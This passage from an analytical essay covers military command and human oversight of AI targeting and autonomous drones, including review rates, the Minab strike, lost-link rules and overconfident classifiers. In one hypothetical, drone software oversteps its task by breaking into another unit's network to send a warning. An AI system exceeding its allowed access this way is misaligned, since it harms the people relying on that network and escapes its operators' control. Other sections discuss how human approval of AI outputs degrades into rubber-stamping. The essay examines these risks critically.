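Singer's other cases show the confusion this habit can cause. Four generals told one battalion commander in Iraq where to position his units during a battle. A brigadier general watching a drone feed in Baghdad told a captain where to place individual soldiers. In Afghanistan, a Marine officer received three incompatible orders: to seize a town 50 miles away, to seize only the road outside it, and to go no further than five miles from his base. As a veteran of the 1991 Gulf War, he felt confident enough to risk his career by seizing the town, but a less experienced officer might have stayed at the base and asked.

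Live pictures also made some commanders more certain even when they were wrong. During Operation Anaconda in Afghanistan in 2002, American commanders watched al-Qaeda fighters cross a mountain and mistook them for Americans, because the plan had put Americans there. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, General Tommy Franks saw American units on a digital map with no Iraqi units nearby, and reportedly concluded that the Americans were idle. They were in one of the hardest fights of the invasion, against groups too small for the map to show. Franks took the lack of Iraqi units on the map as proof that none were there, just as the badly designed patrol drone takes a blank picture as proof that an area is empty.

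One former commander of a drone squadron worried that a lieutenant who learns that "the guys in the back are smarter" will eventually have to make the decisions as a colonel or general, without any experience of making them.

Singer draws on interviews and anecdotes, many of them from officers who resented the interference. He doesn't count the times when a general watching a screen prevented a disaster, so his cases are good evidence of how intervention goes wrong but not of how often it does. He also acknowledges that subordinates have lost battles by misunderstanding their orders.

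### How many machines can one person supervise?

Machines compete for their supervisor's attention too, and it is easier to measure how much they need. Researchers who study how people work with robots use an estimate called fan-out, which is the number of robots one person can keep working. It depends on neglect time, meaning how long a robot can work well without attention, and interaction time, meaning how long the person needs to deal with it:

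fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

Suppose a scout robot can work alone for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of the operator's time. The fan-out is 50 ÷ 10 + 1 = 6. While the first robot works alone, the operator has time to attend to five others.

Fan-out falls when the operator has to approve every action. If each approval takes 10 seconds and the robot can then work for 10 seconds before it needs another, the fan-out is 10 ÷ 10 + 1 = 2. If the robot needs a new approval as soon as the operator has given the last one, its neglect time is zero and the fan-out is 1. An army that planned on one operator for six robots would then need six operators, as many as it would need to steer the robots by hand.

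Even six is an optimistic estimate, because it leaves the operator no spare time and the formula assumes that the robots need attention one at a time. If three need it at once, the third waits 20 seconds. Operators also need time to remember what each robot was doing. If that takes 5 seconds, interaction time rises to 15 seconds and the fan-out falls to about 4.3, so the operator can manage four.

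An operator with forty drones cannot give each one its full 10 seconds and keep them all working. At 10 seconds each, a complete round takes 400 seconds, and each drone spends 340 of them waiting. To keep all forty working, the operator would have to deal with each one in about 1.3 seconds. Designers can partly avoid this tradeoff by lengthening the neglect time, for instance with plays that cover many actions in a single instruction. A rule that requires approval for each action removes that benefit.

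### When approval becomes a formality

An operator can press a button in 1.3 seconds but can hardly examine a target in that time. A whole staff can also approve targets it has hardly examined when software proposes them faster than people can review them.

Ukraine's Avengers software searches video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. Avengers doesn't fire weapons, and people still validate the targets and decide which to strike with scarce munitions. Ukrainian officials say the software only filters information for them. But at that rate, it identifies an asset about every 50 seconds, day and night, and the piece warns that exhausted analysts may "rubber-stamp" recommendations they can't properly re-evaluate.

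Rubber-stamping isn't inevitable. If each identification needed five minutes, reviewing all of them would take 1,000 hours a week, or 25 analysts working 40 hours each. But Ukraine is very short of people, with front-line units at 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength. The piece doesn't include how long its analysts spend on each target or how many mistakes they catch, so rubber-stamping is plausible there but undocumented.

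A commander may not notice when automation bias turns a careful reviewer into one who approves everything. This can happen without anybody deciding to lower the standard. Suppose the software is wrong about two targets in every hundred. A reviewer who approves everything will be right 98 per cent of the time. A careful reviewer who catches nine out of ten mistakes, and wrongly rejects one good target in a hundred, will approve about 97 per cent of targets, so the two reviewers' approval rates look almost the same.

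Commanders can test whether reviewers are catching errors by slipping known false targets into the queue and counting how many they reject. Airports test security screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. If reviewers approve most of the false targets, the approval step is delaying attacks without making them much safer, and the commander should add reviewers or reduce the number of targets.

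Sometimes it is better to drop individual approval. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is designed to destroy Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief piece argues that when dozens of drones arrive together, requiring approval could lead to more deaths than letting the interceptors fire under preset rules. It recommends keeping individual approval for high-stakes decisions that leave a person time to think. That is sensible, although the Patriot shootdowns show that even an interceptor's rules need to account for friendly aircraft.

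### AI targeting in the Iran war

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that they did so with help from the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and command platform built on Palantir software. After a month the total was 13,000. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed in March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data (Common Dreams, *Question for Hegseth*, 2026).

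A rate of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't by itself prove that people barely looked at them. Twenty-one reviewers working at any one time could have spent half an hour on each target, and staff could have prepared many of the targets before the war.

On the first day, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Common Dreams reported in March that at least 175 people had died. Common Dreams, citing the New York Times, also reported that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily concluded that US forces were responsible. The forces had been attacking an Iranian base next door, which had once included the school building. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

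The part AI played is much less certain. Media reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. O'Connor writes that, according to former officials, AI-supported systems in the war largely performed as programmed and the people behind them may be unable to keep up. People and software could both have contributed. If a database still listed the school as part of the base, software could have processed the entry correctly and passed on the mistake.

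Critics also warned at a hearing in Washington on 16 September that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing covered military AI in general as well as Iran. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review targets. In October the head of the UN's disarmament research institute said AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making", according to Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026). These are informed opinions, but none is backed by a measurement of how long reviewers in the Iran war had.

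Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, says that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that copies existing procedures can produce the same errors faster. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters most. If the reports about outdated intelligence are right, a second approval could have saved the school only if, as with Patriot, it had drawn on different information, such as a recent photograph of the building.

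Feldstein also thinks leaders have confused the speed and number of strikes with progress towards victory, a complaint that resembles Singer's question about who was doing the general's job. O'Connor writes that in July Cooper reportedly told Washington that his list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". The war was still going on in late November. A headquarters that is busy approving targets can neglect the question of whether hitting them will end the war.

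### Will AI draw decisions upward?

Defense One (2017) claimed that every improvement in information technology has led to more centralised control. Prussian generals complained about constant telegrams from headquarters, and American soldiers in the Second World War complained about the radio. Several officers expect AI to continue the pattern. In the U.S. Army's list of officers' papers, Albanese (2025) warns that senior commanders may feel less need to delegate because they will see the same information as their juniors at the same moment. Corrado (2025) describes a junior commander who departs slightly from what his superiors expected. They see it on the feed and step in, and after enough of this he stops deciding for himself.

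Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same technology. McDonald (2025) argues that a shared picture lets subordinates act independently because each can see what the others are doing. At the river, a lieutenant who can see that nobody is watching the ford doesn't have to ask the captain about it. McLamb (2020) thinks AI could help junior officers compare thousands of possible plans, but only if their superiors explicitly hand over authority and resist the temptation to centralise.

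Enemies may also force commanders to loosen their control. In Iraq and Afghanistan, good networks tied every American unit to higher command, but Breaking Defense (2017) pointed out that better-equipped adversaries had studied how to cut those networks, which would leave commanders unable to micromanage. Even a working link can be dangerous to use, because radio and network traffic are the main reasons enemies find command posts, according to an article from CEPA, a US think tank. The article concludes from Ukraine that commanders who can't stop directing fights by radio and video will die.

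Defense One's historical rule is too simple. According to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, the Prussians developed mission command largely because nineteenth-century technology had made armies too fast and too spread out for one person to direct. AI speeds up messages, which tends to move decisions up the chain of command, but it also speeds up fighting, which tends to move them down.

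Senior commanders will probably make the decisions when the network is good and there is time to think, and juniors will have to make them when the network is jammed or the fight is too fast. That would be a reasonable division of labour only if juniors had stayed in practice at making decisions.

Some decisions may move into the software instead. The same article predicts that junior leaders will follow AI recommendations without much scrutiny, especially under time pressure. If headquarters chose the software and set its priorities, a lieutenant who accepts every suggestion is carrying out headquarters' wishes, even without radio contact. Steele (2020), another officer on the Army's list, proposes giving drone swarms their orders as pre-programmed mission profiles. Jamming communications won't remove preferences that a commander's staff have already built into the software. An army could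 therefore look decentralised on its organisation chart even though one office made most of its choices months earlier.

### When tight control is worth it

Complaints about micromanagement can also go too far. Lamb's *The Micromanagement Myth and Mission Command* (2020) reviewed civilian oversight of American military operations since the Second World War and concluded that too little oversight had done far more harm than too much. He thinks some failures that people remember as meddling, including the intervention in Somalia, were really cases of neglect.

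Most of his evidence concerns presidents and generals, so it doesn't show that a colonel should direct a platoon. But he finds the same problem inside the armed forces. He argues that in Iraq and Afghanistan, senior officers were so wary of micromanaging that they didn't make brigade commanders adopt tactics that had clearly worked elsewhere.

The Lebanon war also supports his argument. The Winograd Commission found no sign that Israel's political leaders knew the details of the fighting in real time. It also found no serious discussion of whether the final ground attack could achieve anything useful in 60 hours. Israel's war effort was harmed both by officers who changed orders in mid-battle and by leaders who asked too few questions.

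Lamb's rule is that superiors should override a subordinate only when their broader view shows them a danger the subordinate can't see. Remembering that they handled things differently as captains isn't a good enough reason. By this standard, the general in Singer's story could justifiably have chosen a smaller bomb if he knew of secret talks with the village next door, but not because he had spent two hours watching the same video as the drone's crew.

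President Lyndon Johnson insisted on personally approving targets in North Vietnam and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, boasted that his generals couldn't bomb "the smallest outhouse" without checking with him. He had good reason to keep some of those decisions, since a bomb on a Soviet ship or across the Chinese border could have widened the war. That reason didn't apply to minor targets, so he could have reserved the dangerous ones, as the company commander reserved the demolition of the bridge, and left the rest to the air force.

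The Minab strike killed more than 150 civilians and damaged the American case for the war, so it is the kind of mistake that justifies close control. It also shows where commanders can use such control without losing many targets. A missile launcher may drive away during a review, but a school or a barracks will still be there in an hour. Suppose 900 of 1,000 targets are buildings, and a half-hour review would let 50 of the 100 mobile targets escape. The commander could review only the buildings, lose very few of them, and still spot a school that an old database had listed as part of a base. Strikes on the mobile targets would need another safeguard, such as a limit on where forces may attack them.

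## What happens when an operation goes off-script?

An operation goes off-script when it runs into circumstances that its planners, or the system's designers and testers, did not foresee. Commanders then often lose the time for a second look at a target and the communications link a reviewer needs to call off the strike. Both human subordinates and machines then have to manage with whatever the commander supplied beforehand.

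### The bridge at dawn

Suppose a column of 60 vehicles has to cross a river at 0600 to reach a battalion that the enemy has surrounded. In one version of the story, the commander sends a lieutenant's platoon ahead with this order:

> The battalion will run out of ammunition this morning, so the column has to start crossing at dawn. Watch the bridge and warn us of anything that could stop it.

In the other version, four unarmed drones go instead. Their instructions are to watch the bridge until 0550, report vehicles and obstacles, and then scout the road on the far bank.

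At 0430 enemy shells destroy the bridge, and jamming blocks every radio nearby. The column will leave its assembly area, 12 kilometres back, at 0500. At 0540 it will pass the last junction where it could turn off towards a smaller bridge upstream. Beyond the junction, the road runs along an embankment too narrow for tanks to turn round.

The lieutenant knows the bridge mattered only because of the column, so reporting that it is gone is now more urgent than watching the rubble. By 0440 he can have two soldiers driving back to meet the column and a sergeant on the way to look at the smaller bridge. He keeps the rest at the river because engineers may want to build a crossing there. If the order had said only "watch the bridge until 0600", he would still have guessed that somebody wanted to hear about the collapse, but he might not have known that a column was coming or how little time he had.

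A subordinate can't know from the commander's intent whether the small bridge will carry a tank, or whether another brigade has the upstream road until seven. While there is time to ask, he should send the facts back and let the commander choose the route. The U.S. Army manual has a warning about this from the German advance through the Ardennes in May 1940. Some junior commanders disliked their assigned routes and made their own decisions, which put the timetable at risk for everybody behind them. On the second day, General von Kleist threatened offenders with the death penalty.

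The drones depend on a lost-link rule, an instruction that takes effect when the radio fails. Somebody has to choose it before take-off, and there are four common-sense choices:

| Rule | What the drones do | When the rule suits the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Circle over the broken bridge until somebody calls | The jamming will soon stop |
| Return | Wait ten minutes, then fly back to the launch site | People there can use what the drones recorded |
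| Continue | Watch the bridge until 0550, then scout the far bank | Only the radio has failed, and the plan is still good |
| Search | Fly along the river looking for another crossing | The drones can recognise a usable crossing and get the news back |

On this morning, the column gets a warning in time only because of the return rule. The drones leave at 0440, fly the 12 kilometres in 12 minutes, and land beside the assembly area with pictures of the wreck eight minutes before the column sets off. The rule's designers probably just wanted to avoid losing drones. If the launch site had been on the other side of the hills, or if nobody had looked at the recordings, the column would have driven onto the embankment.

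The search rule achieves nothing here, although it looks the most intelligent of the four. The drones might find the smaller bridge by 0445, but they can't report it until they leave the jammed area. Somebody also has to define what counts as a crossing, and from the air a farm bridge that can hold only a tractor may look much like one that can hold a tank. The rule applies only because somebody foresaw the loss of a bridge. If the enemy had left the bridge standing and mined the road leading to it, a rule about missing bridges would not have helped.

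All four rules cover the loss of radio contact, but they don't cover the loss of the bridge unless the designers added a check for it. Under the continue rule, the drones fly to the far bank at 0550, and if the jamming then lifts, they report that the road there is clear. The report is true, but an officer who heard it could easily assume that the bridge was still there.

The commander can also give the drones different rules. One could fly home, two could stay over the bridge, and one could search upstream before flying home. That way, a wrong guess about the situation wastes only part of the force. The lieutenant divided his platoon in much the same way for the same reason.

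### Why people wait

On the night of 9 July 1943, American paratroopers dropping into Sicily were supposed to form a buffer between the landing beaches and the enemy inland, but winds of up to 40 knots blew them far from their drop zones. According to the U.S. Army, small groups attacked whatever nearby looked German or Italian instead of hiding or spending hours trying to regroup. They cut communication lines, blocked roads and set ambushes. A fraction of the planned force dealt with 16 pillboxes that controlled key roads, and 85 men from one company seized a bridge. The highest German estimates put the paratroopers' numbers at ten times the true figure.

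These men had an intent to fall back on, and it was unusually easy to serve. A handful of soldiers could do so almost anywhere, because any blocked road kept the enemy away from the beaches a little longer. A scattered company of bridge-builders, each group with one section of the bridge, could have shown just as much initiative and built nothing. The manual also tells the story to inspire its readers, crediting a popular web article, and leaves out any groups that wandered about and achieved little.

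Eleven months later, on D-Day, German tank crews near Caen were in almost the opposite position. They were together, their equipment worked and they had a headquarters to ask. They belonged to the 21st Panzer Division, the only German armoured division stationed around Caen, according to WorldCat's catalogue summary of *The combat history of the 21. Panzer Division*. HistoryNet reports that three of the division's regiments stood beside their warmed-up vehicles for several critical hours before they were ordered to attack a small British force.

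The German high command delayed because it expected a feint in Normandy and wanted to learn where the real landing was before using its few reserves. The decision to keep control of them was partly sensible. The German army had developed mission tactics, but that tradition was of little use to regiments whose superiors had kept the important decision for themselves.

Fear of blame can stop people from acting even when they know the purpose of an operation. In October 1944 an American bomb set off the demolition charges on a bridge in Cologne, destroying the bridge. Kamenir writes that Hitler then had the charges removed from other bridges until the Allies were within five miles, allowed demolition only on a written order, and had the officers "responsible" for the lost bridge court-martialled. Officers at the other bridges became afraid of both blowing them up too soon and letting the enemy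 capture them.

One of those bridges was at Remagen, where American troops arrived on 7 March 1945. According to Time magazine's report that year, their division commander had given them a very loose order to keep going, try to establish a crossing if they reached the Rhine, and hold it. On the German side, one captain had command only in an emergency, another was in charge of the demolition, and the anti-aircraft commander answered to neither. The Americans took the bridge, partly because the Germans hesitated and partly because the charges they set off failed to bring it down. Four days later a special court tried and executed two German officers, according to the local-history page *GEORGE ROGERS and the BRIDGE at REMAGEN*. The executions would have given officers at other bridges even more reason to want their orders in writing.

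The way an army assigns blame can change a reasonable person's choice. Suppose that sending men to the smaller bridge would be a mistake one time in five, and staying put would be a mistake four times in five. If the army gives the lieutenant 10 units of blame for wrongly acting and none for wrongly waiting, his expected blame is 2 if he acts and zero if he waits, so he waits. If the army blames both mistakes equally, his expected blame is still 2 if he acts but 8 if he waits, so he goes. The American army went further in its 1941 field regulations, stating that "inaction and neglect of opportunities will warrant more severe censure" than an error of judgement. That is a good correction for a timid army, but it could make matters worse in an army whose officers already ignore their assigned routes.

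Some officers wait out of habit, even though they have the authority to act. On the evening of 13 May 1940, with German troops crossing the Meuse at Sedan, the French general Lafontaine had two infantry regiments and two battalions of light tanks for a counter-attack. He took nine hours to order it, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog. He had been trained to prepare carefully, and he also faced faulty communications and roads full of retreating soldiers. Meanwhile, the Germans brought tanks over the river. French doctrine assumed good communications and an equally deliberate enemy, so it served officers badly once both assumptions failed.

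The habit of asking for instructions has a similar effect but starts lower in the chain of command. A lieutenant whose superiors kept changing his orders in mid-battle, as Israeli commanders did in Lebanon in 2006, has learned that his decisions don't last. If his radio fails, he may spend the first half-hour trying to fix it instead of acting on his own judgment.

### A platoon leader's mistake

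Human judgement also fails when people act. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. They were 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight, had taken casualties and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and getting closer. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location, wounding two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

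Ramos had more advantages than most platoon leaders, including aircraft overhead, working radios and elite soldiers. He trusted them, and every report agreed. But the reports may not have been as independent as they seemed. If three observers each independently mistake a friend for an enemy one time in ten, all three will be wrong together one time in a thousand. If the radio intercepts have led all three to expect an enemy in the same place, they could all be wrong together close to one time in ten. Twenty hours of fighting would make it harder to tell whether the reports were independent.

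Ramos thinks that AI systems combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome. Software that received only the intercepts and the two sightings, as he did, would have had no contradiction to flag, but it might have prevented the shot if it also had the positions of his own soldiers.

Ramos still opposes letting machines make the decision. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. But in a city street, a child crouching by the road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a figure at a window might be hanging out washing or getting ready to fire. He argues that soldiers use context and social cues to tell these apart, while software only compares patterns.

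His own story is awkward evidence for this view, because experienced people with good information got it wrong. Such errors were common. CNA (2018), a US research organisation, attributes about half of all civilian casualties caused by American forces in Afghanistan to misidentification, as when troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. CNA would judge safeguards by whether they prevent mistaken attacks rather than focus on whether a person is in control.

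Ramos's judgement helped only after the shot, when he heard the panicked call on the radio and immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. This had practical as well as moral value, because a commander who hears at once what went wrong can stop others from repeating it.

Paul Scharre, another former Ranger, describes a better example of judgement before a shot. He told Freethink's *Should war robots have “license to kill?”* that a farmer spotted his sniper team on a mountaintop between Afghanistan and Pakistan. The team expected fighters to attack, but a young girl came instead, scouting for the Taliban. The law of war might have let them treat her as part of the fighting, but nobody wanted to shoot her. "How would you even begin to write down those rules ahead of time?" Scharre asked in a speech, according to Pulse, a Kenyan news site.

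It is easy to write a rule against shooting children after hearing the story, but Scharre's question is harder to answer for a case nobody has described yet. The two accounts suggest that soldiers can be good at interpreting an unexpected person and bad at noticing that several reports share one mistake. Two anecdotes can't establish that, but it would be sensible to have an officer judge unexpected people and a computer check whether reports share a mistake.

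### Stopping, carrying on and exceeding the task

Machines that leave the conditions they were built for can fail by stopping when they should act. Designers often make stopping the default because a stationary vehicle rarely hurts anyone on a test range, but in war delay can hurt people too. According to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, evacuating a wounded Ukrainian soldier now takes 24 to 72 hours, and one man lost a leg to a shrapnel wound that should have been easy to treat. An ambulance robot that stops to wait for a signal makes that delay longer.

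They can also carry on confidently when they should stop. The confidence often comes from the way a classifier works. Suppose the drones' software knows two kinds of bridge, "clear" and "blocked", and has learned to recognise a blockage by vehicles and barricades. It gives each category a score and then turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. If "clear" scores a and "blocked" scores b, the probability it reports for "clear" is

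eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ).

If the bridge has fallen into the river, the picture shows no vehicles or barricades, so the software might score "clear" at 4 and "blocked" at 0.5. It would then report with 97 per cent confidence that the bridge is clear. That figure compares the two known categories and does not measure how strange the picture is. A commander who set a 90 per cent threshold to keep out doubtful reports would still receive this one.

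Some existing weapons carry on regardless of what happens after launch. The political scientist Michael Horowitz told Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that armed forces have used some fire-and-forget missiles since the 1980s. A pilot launches one at a suspected enemy radar, and after some distance the missile switches on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises it after launch, even though the radar might be on the roof of a school. Armed forces have mostly accepted this because the alternative was much less accurate bombing. The missile also looks for one distinctive kind of signal during a single flight, so it has fewer chances to encounter something unexpected than a drone searching for targets over a town.

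Newer weapons loosen those restrictions. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut about two years ago in which a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants. The drones' manufacturer said of the selected area, "we know everything will be dead". That would include anyone who enters the area unexpectedly, such as a medic or a soldier trying to surrender.

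The Russian drone sent to the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia seems to have failed differently. Its software probably selected some propane tanks as the target, but the drone didn't reach them. Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back*, which draws on a New York Times investigation, reports that it exploded nearby and killed three civilians, including a 19-year-old student. Public accounts don't explain why it fell short. Every armed drone needs a rule for attacks it can't complete, and over a town it matters a great deal whether that rule disarms the warhead.

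A machine can also exceed its task, and a commander may be slow to recognise this because it can look like initiative. Suppose software on the jammed drones broke into a neighbouring brigade's network to send its warning about the bridge. The warning might save the column, but the break-in might disable the brigade's artillery. A lieutenant considering this would know that the network belonged to somebody else and that people were relying on it. A limit written only in the drones' instructions may not stop them, so engineers should also deny them access to the network.

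### Can a person take over in time?

Designers often address these problems by having the machine hand control to a person when it gets into difficulty. The person then has to notice the handover, work out what has happened, decide what to do and do it, all before it is too late.

Suppose the drones are holding over the broken bridge and the jamming lifts at 0535, five minutes before the column reaches the junction. The operator takes a minute to notice, three to go through the pictures from four drones, one to realise that the column must turn off and two to reach its commander. The warning arrives at 0542, when the column is already on the embankment. If the drones sent a picture of the gap first, the operator could skip the three-minute search and reach the commander at 0539. Designers can save more time here by choosing what the drones send first than the operator could by hurrying.

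A handover also tends to come at the worst moment, because the machine hands back control in the cases that are hardest to understand. In Ukraine, distance adds to the problem. The Cipher Brief reports that Russia's Rubicon drone unit has hunted Ukrainian drone operators so effectively that one brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its operators in a week. Ukraine's defence minister therefore wants operators to be able to work from anywhere in the country. Armed ground robots have already held front-line positions for 45 days under remote control, with people reloading them every 48 hours. Moving operators back protects them, but it makes them more dependent on the communications link and leaves nobody nearby to take over when it fails.

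Even an operator with enough time needs the judgement to use it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that relying on AI wears this judgement away. They draw on the Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz's idea of coup d'œil, a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see the decisive point. Officers develop this ability through education, experience and making their own decisions. If they repeatedly accept a machine's recommendations, they get less practice at deciding for themselves, and automation bias becomes a habit.

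Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted demonstrably wrong automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time. They also cite a review that found people working with AI can do better than people alone, though they say this advantage disappears when people stop checking. Both findings concern how people behave while using a machine. A study of whether judgement wears away would have to follow officers for several years, then take away the software and compare their decisions with those of officers who had trained without it. Such a decline is plausible, because people lose skills they don't use, but this evidence doesn't show how fast it happens or how much practice would prevent it.

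Their idea of "algorithmic monoculture" is easier to apply to the bridge. It means that people who rely on similar AI systems share the same blind spots. If headquarters and the drones both use a map that wrongly lists the small upstream bridge as strong enough for tanks, checking one against the other will not reveal the mistake. A sergeant who walks onto the bridge and looks at the beams might find it.

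They also warn that designers build political and ethical choices into software, where commanders don't see them. As a small example, a manufacturer who sets every drone to fly home when it loses its link has decided that saving the drone usually matters more than finishing the task. An officer who leaves the setting alone has adopted that priority, perhaps without knowing it.

### Preparing for the unexpected

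Units can prepare for unexpected events by rehearsing the losses those events tend to cause, such as losing the radio, the leader or the route. When German fire killed a lieutenant in the Argonne Forest in October 1918, a sergeant took over the platoon. Later a machine gun killed or wounded nine men in the group he had sent round the German flank. Corporal Alvin York was the highest-ranking man still unhurt, so he took charge of the other seven, and the group brought back 132 prisoners. They didn't need to foresee the machine gun, because they already had a rule for who commanded next. A group of drones needs a similar rule in case it loses the drone that coordinates the rest.

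Rehearsal also shortens orders. Before the Germans crossed the Meuse in 1940, one regiment's order read, "Act in accordance with War Game 'Koblenz.' Execute at 1600 hours today." The troops had practised the crossing for months, according to the blog Breach Bang Clear. After that much practice, an officer cut off from his commander knows roughly what the units on either side of him will do.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat recommend "cognitive red-teaming" for officers who use AI, which means assigning someone to argue against the recommended decision. They also recommend that commanders write down their reasoning, log possible biases, and maintain an analogue fallback for when the system fails. At the bridge, the fallback is two soldiers with a vehicle and a written message. It works only if somebody has practised sending messengers and the column commander knows to expect them.

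Fallback rules take less effort than rehearsals, and a machine will follow them equally reliably at any hour. The commander should choose them for each mission, because a rule that suits one can ruin another. Returning to the launch site was right for the drones when the site was beside the column, but it would be wrong for a drone carrying blood to a field hospital two minutes ahead. The commander therefore needs to know which conditions the machine handles badly. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the US policy group ARI, calls for certification to identify these conditions before the military awards a contract.

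The enemy can learn the rules too. If the drones always return home when jammed, the enemy can take them out of the battle with a cheap jammer. The commander can vary the rule between missions or between drones, but the operators then have more versions to remember.

Freedom that narrows as uncertainty grows is the only one of these remedies that doesn't require somebody to foresee the particular event. Suppose that stopping costs 5 because the task goes undone, and that carrying on costs nothing if the plan is still good and C if the plan has failed. The machine should carry on as long as

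(chance that the plan has failed) × C < 5.

Suppose also that events upset a plan like this one every two hours on average. The chance that the plan has failed after t hours without contact is then 1 − e^(−t/2). For the unarmed drones, which might waste a flight or send a misleading report, C might be 10, so they should carry on until that chance reaches one half, after about 83 minutes. For armed drones, which might attack the wrong people, C might be 1,000, so they should stop once the chance reaches one in 200, after about 36 seconds.

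Jamming is a sign of trouble, because an enemy often jams radios just before attacking. In an example with invented numbers, jamming means there is already a 30 per cent chance that the plan has failed. The unarmed drones should then carry on for only about 40 minutes, while the armed ones should stop at once, so one lost-link rule can't suit both.

A machine may instead need more freedom to do some things. The evacuation vehicle that Hepworth and colleagues imagined needed more freedom to choose its route once it lost contact. A machine in that position should still have less freedom to use force or enter another unit's area.

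Narrowing depends on measuring uncertainty, and software that reports a missing bridge as clear with 97 per cent confidence will not restrict itself. It is safer to use signs that don't depend on the software's own confidence, such as the time since the last contact or a disagreement between two sensors. For example, a laser measuring the distance to the road surface would detect water where the camera software reported a clear bridge. The drones could then stop reporting the bridge as clear and carry the raw pictures back to someone who would recognise the gap.
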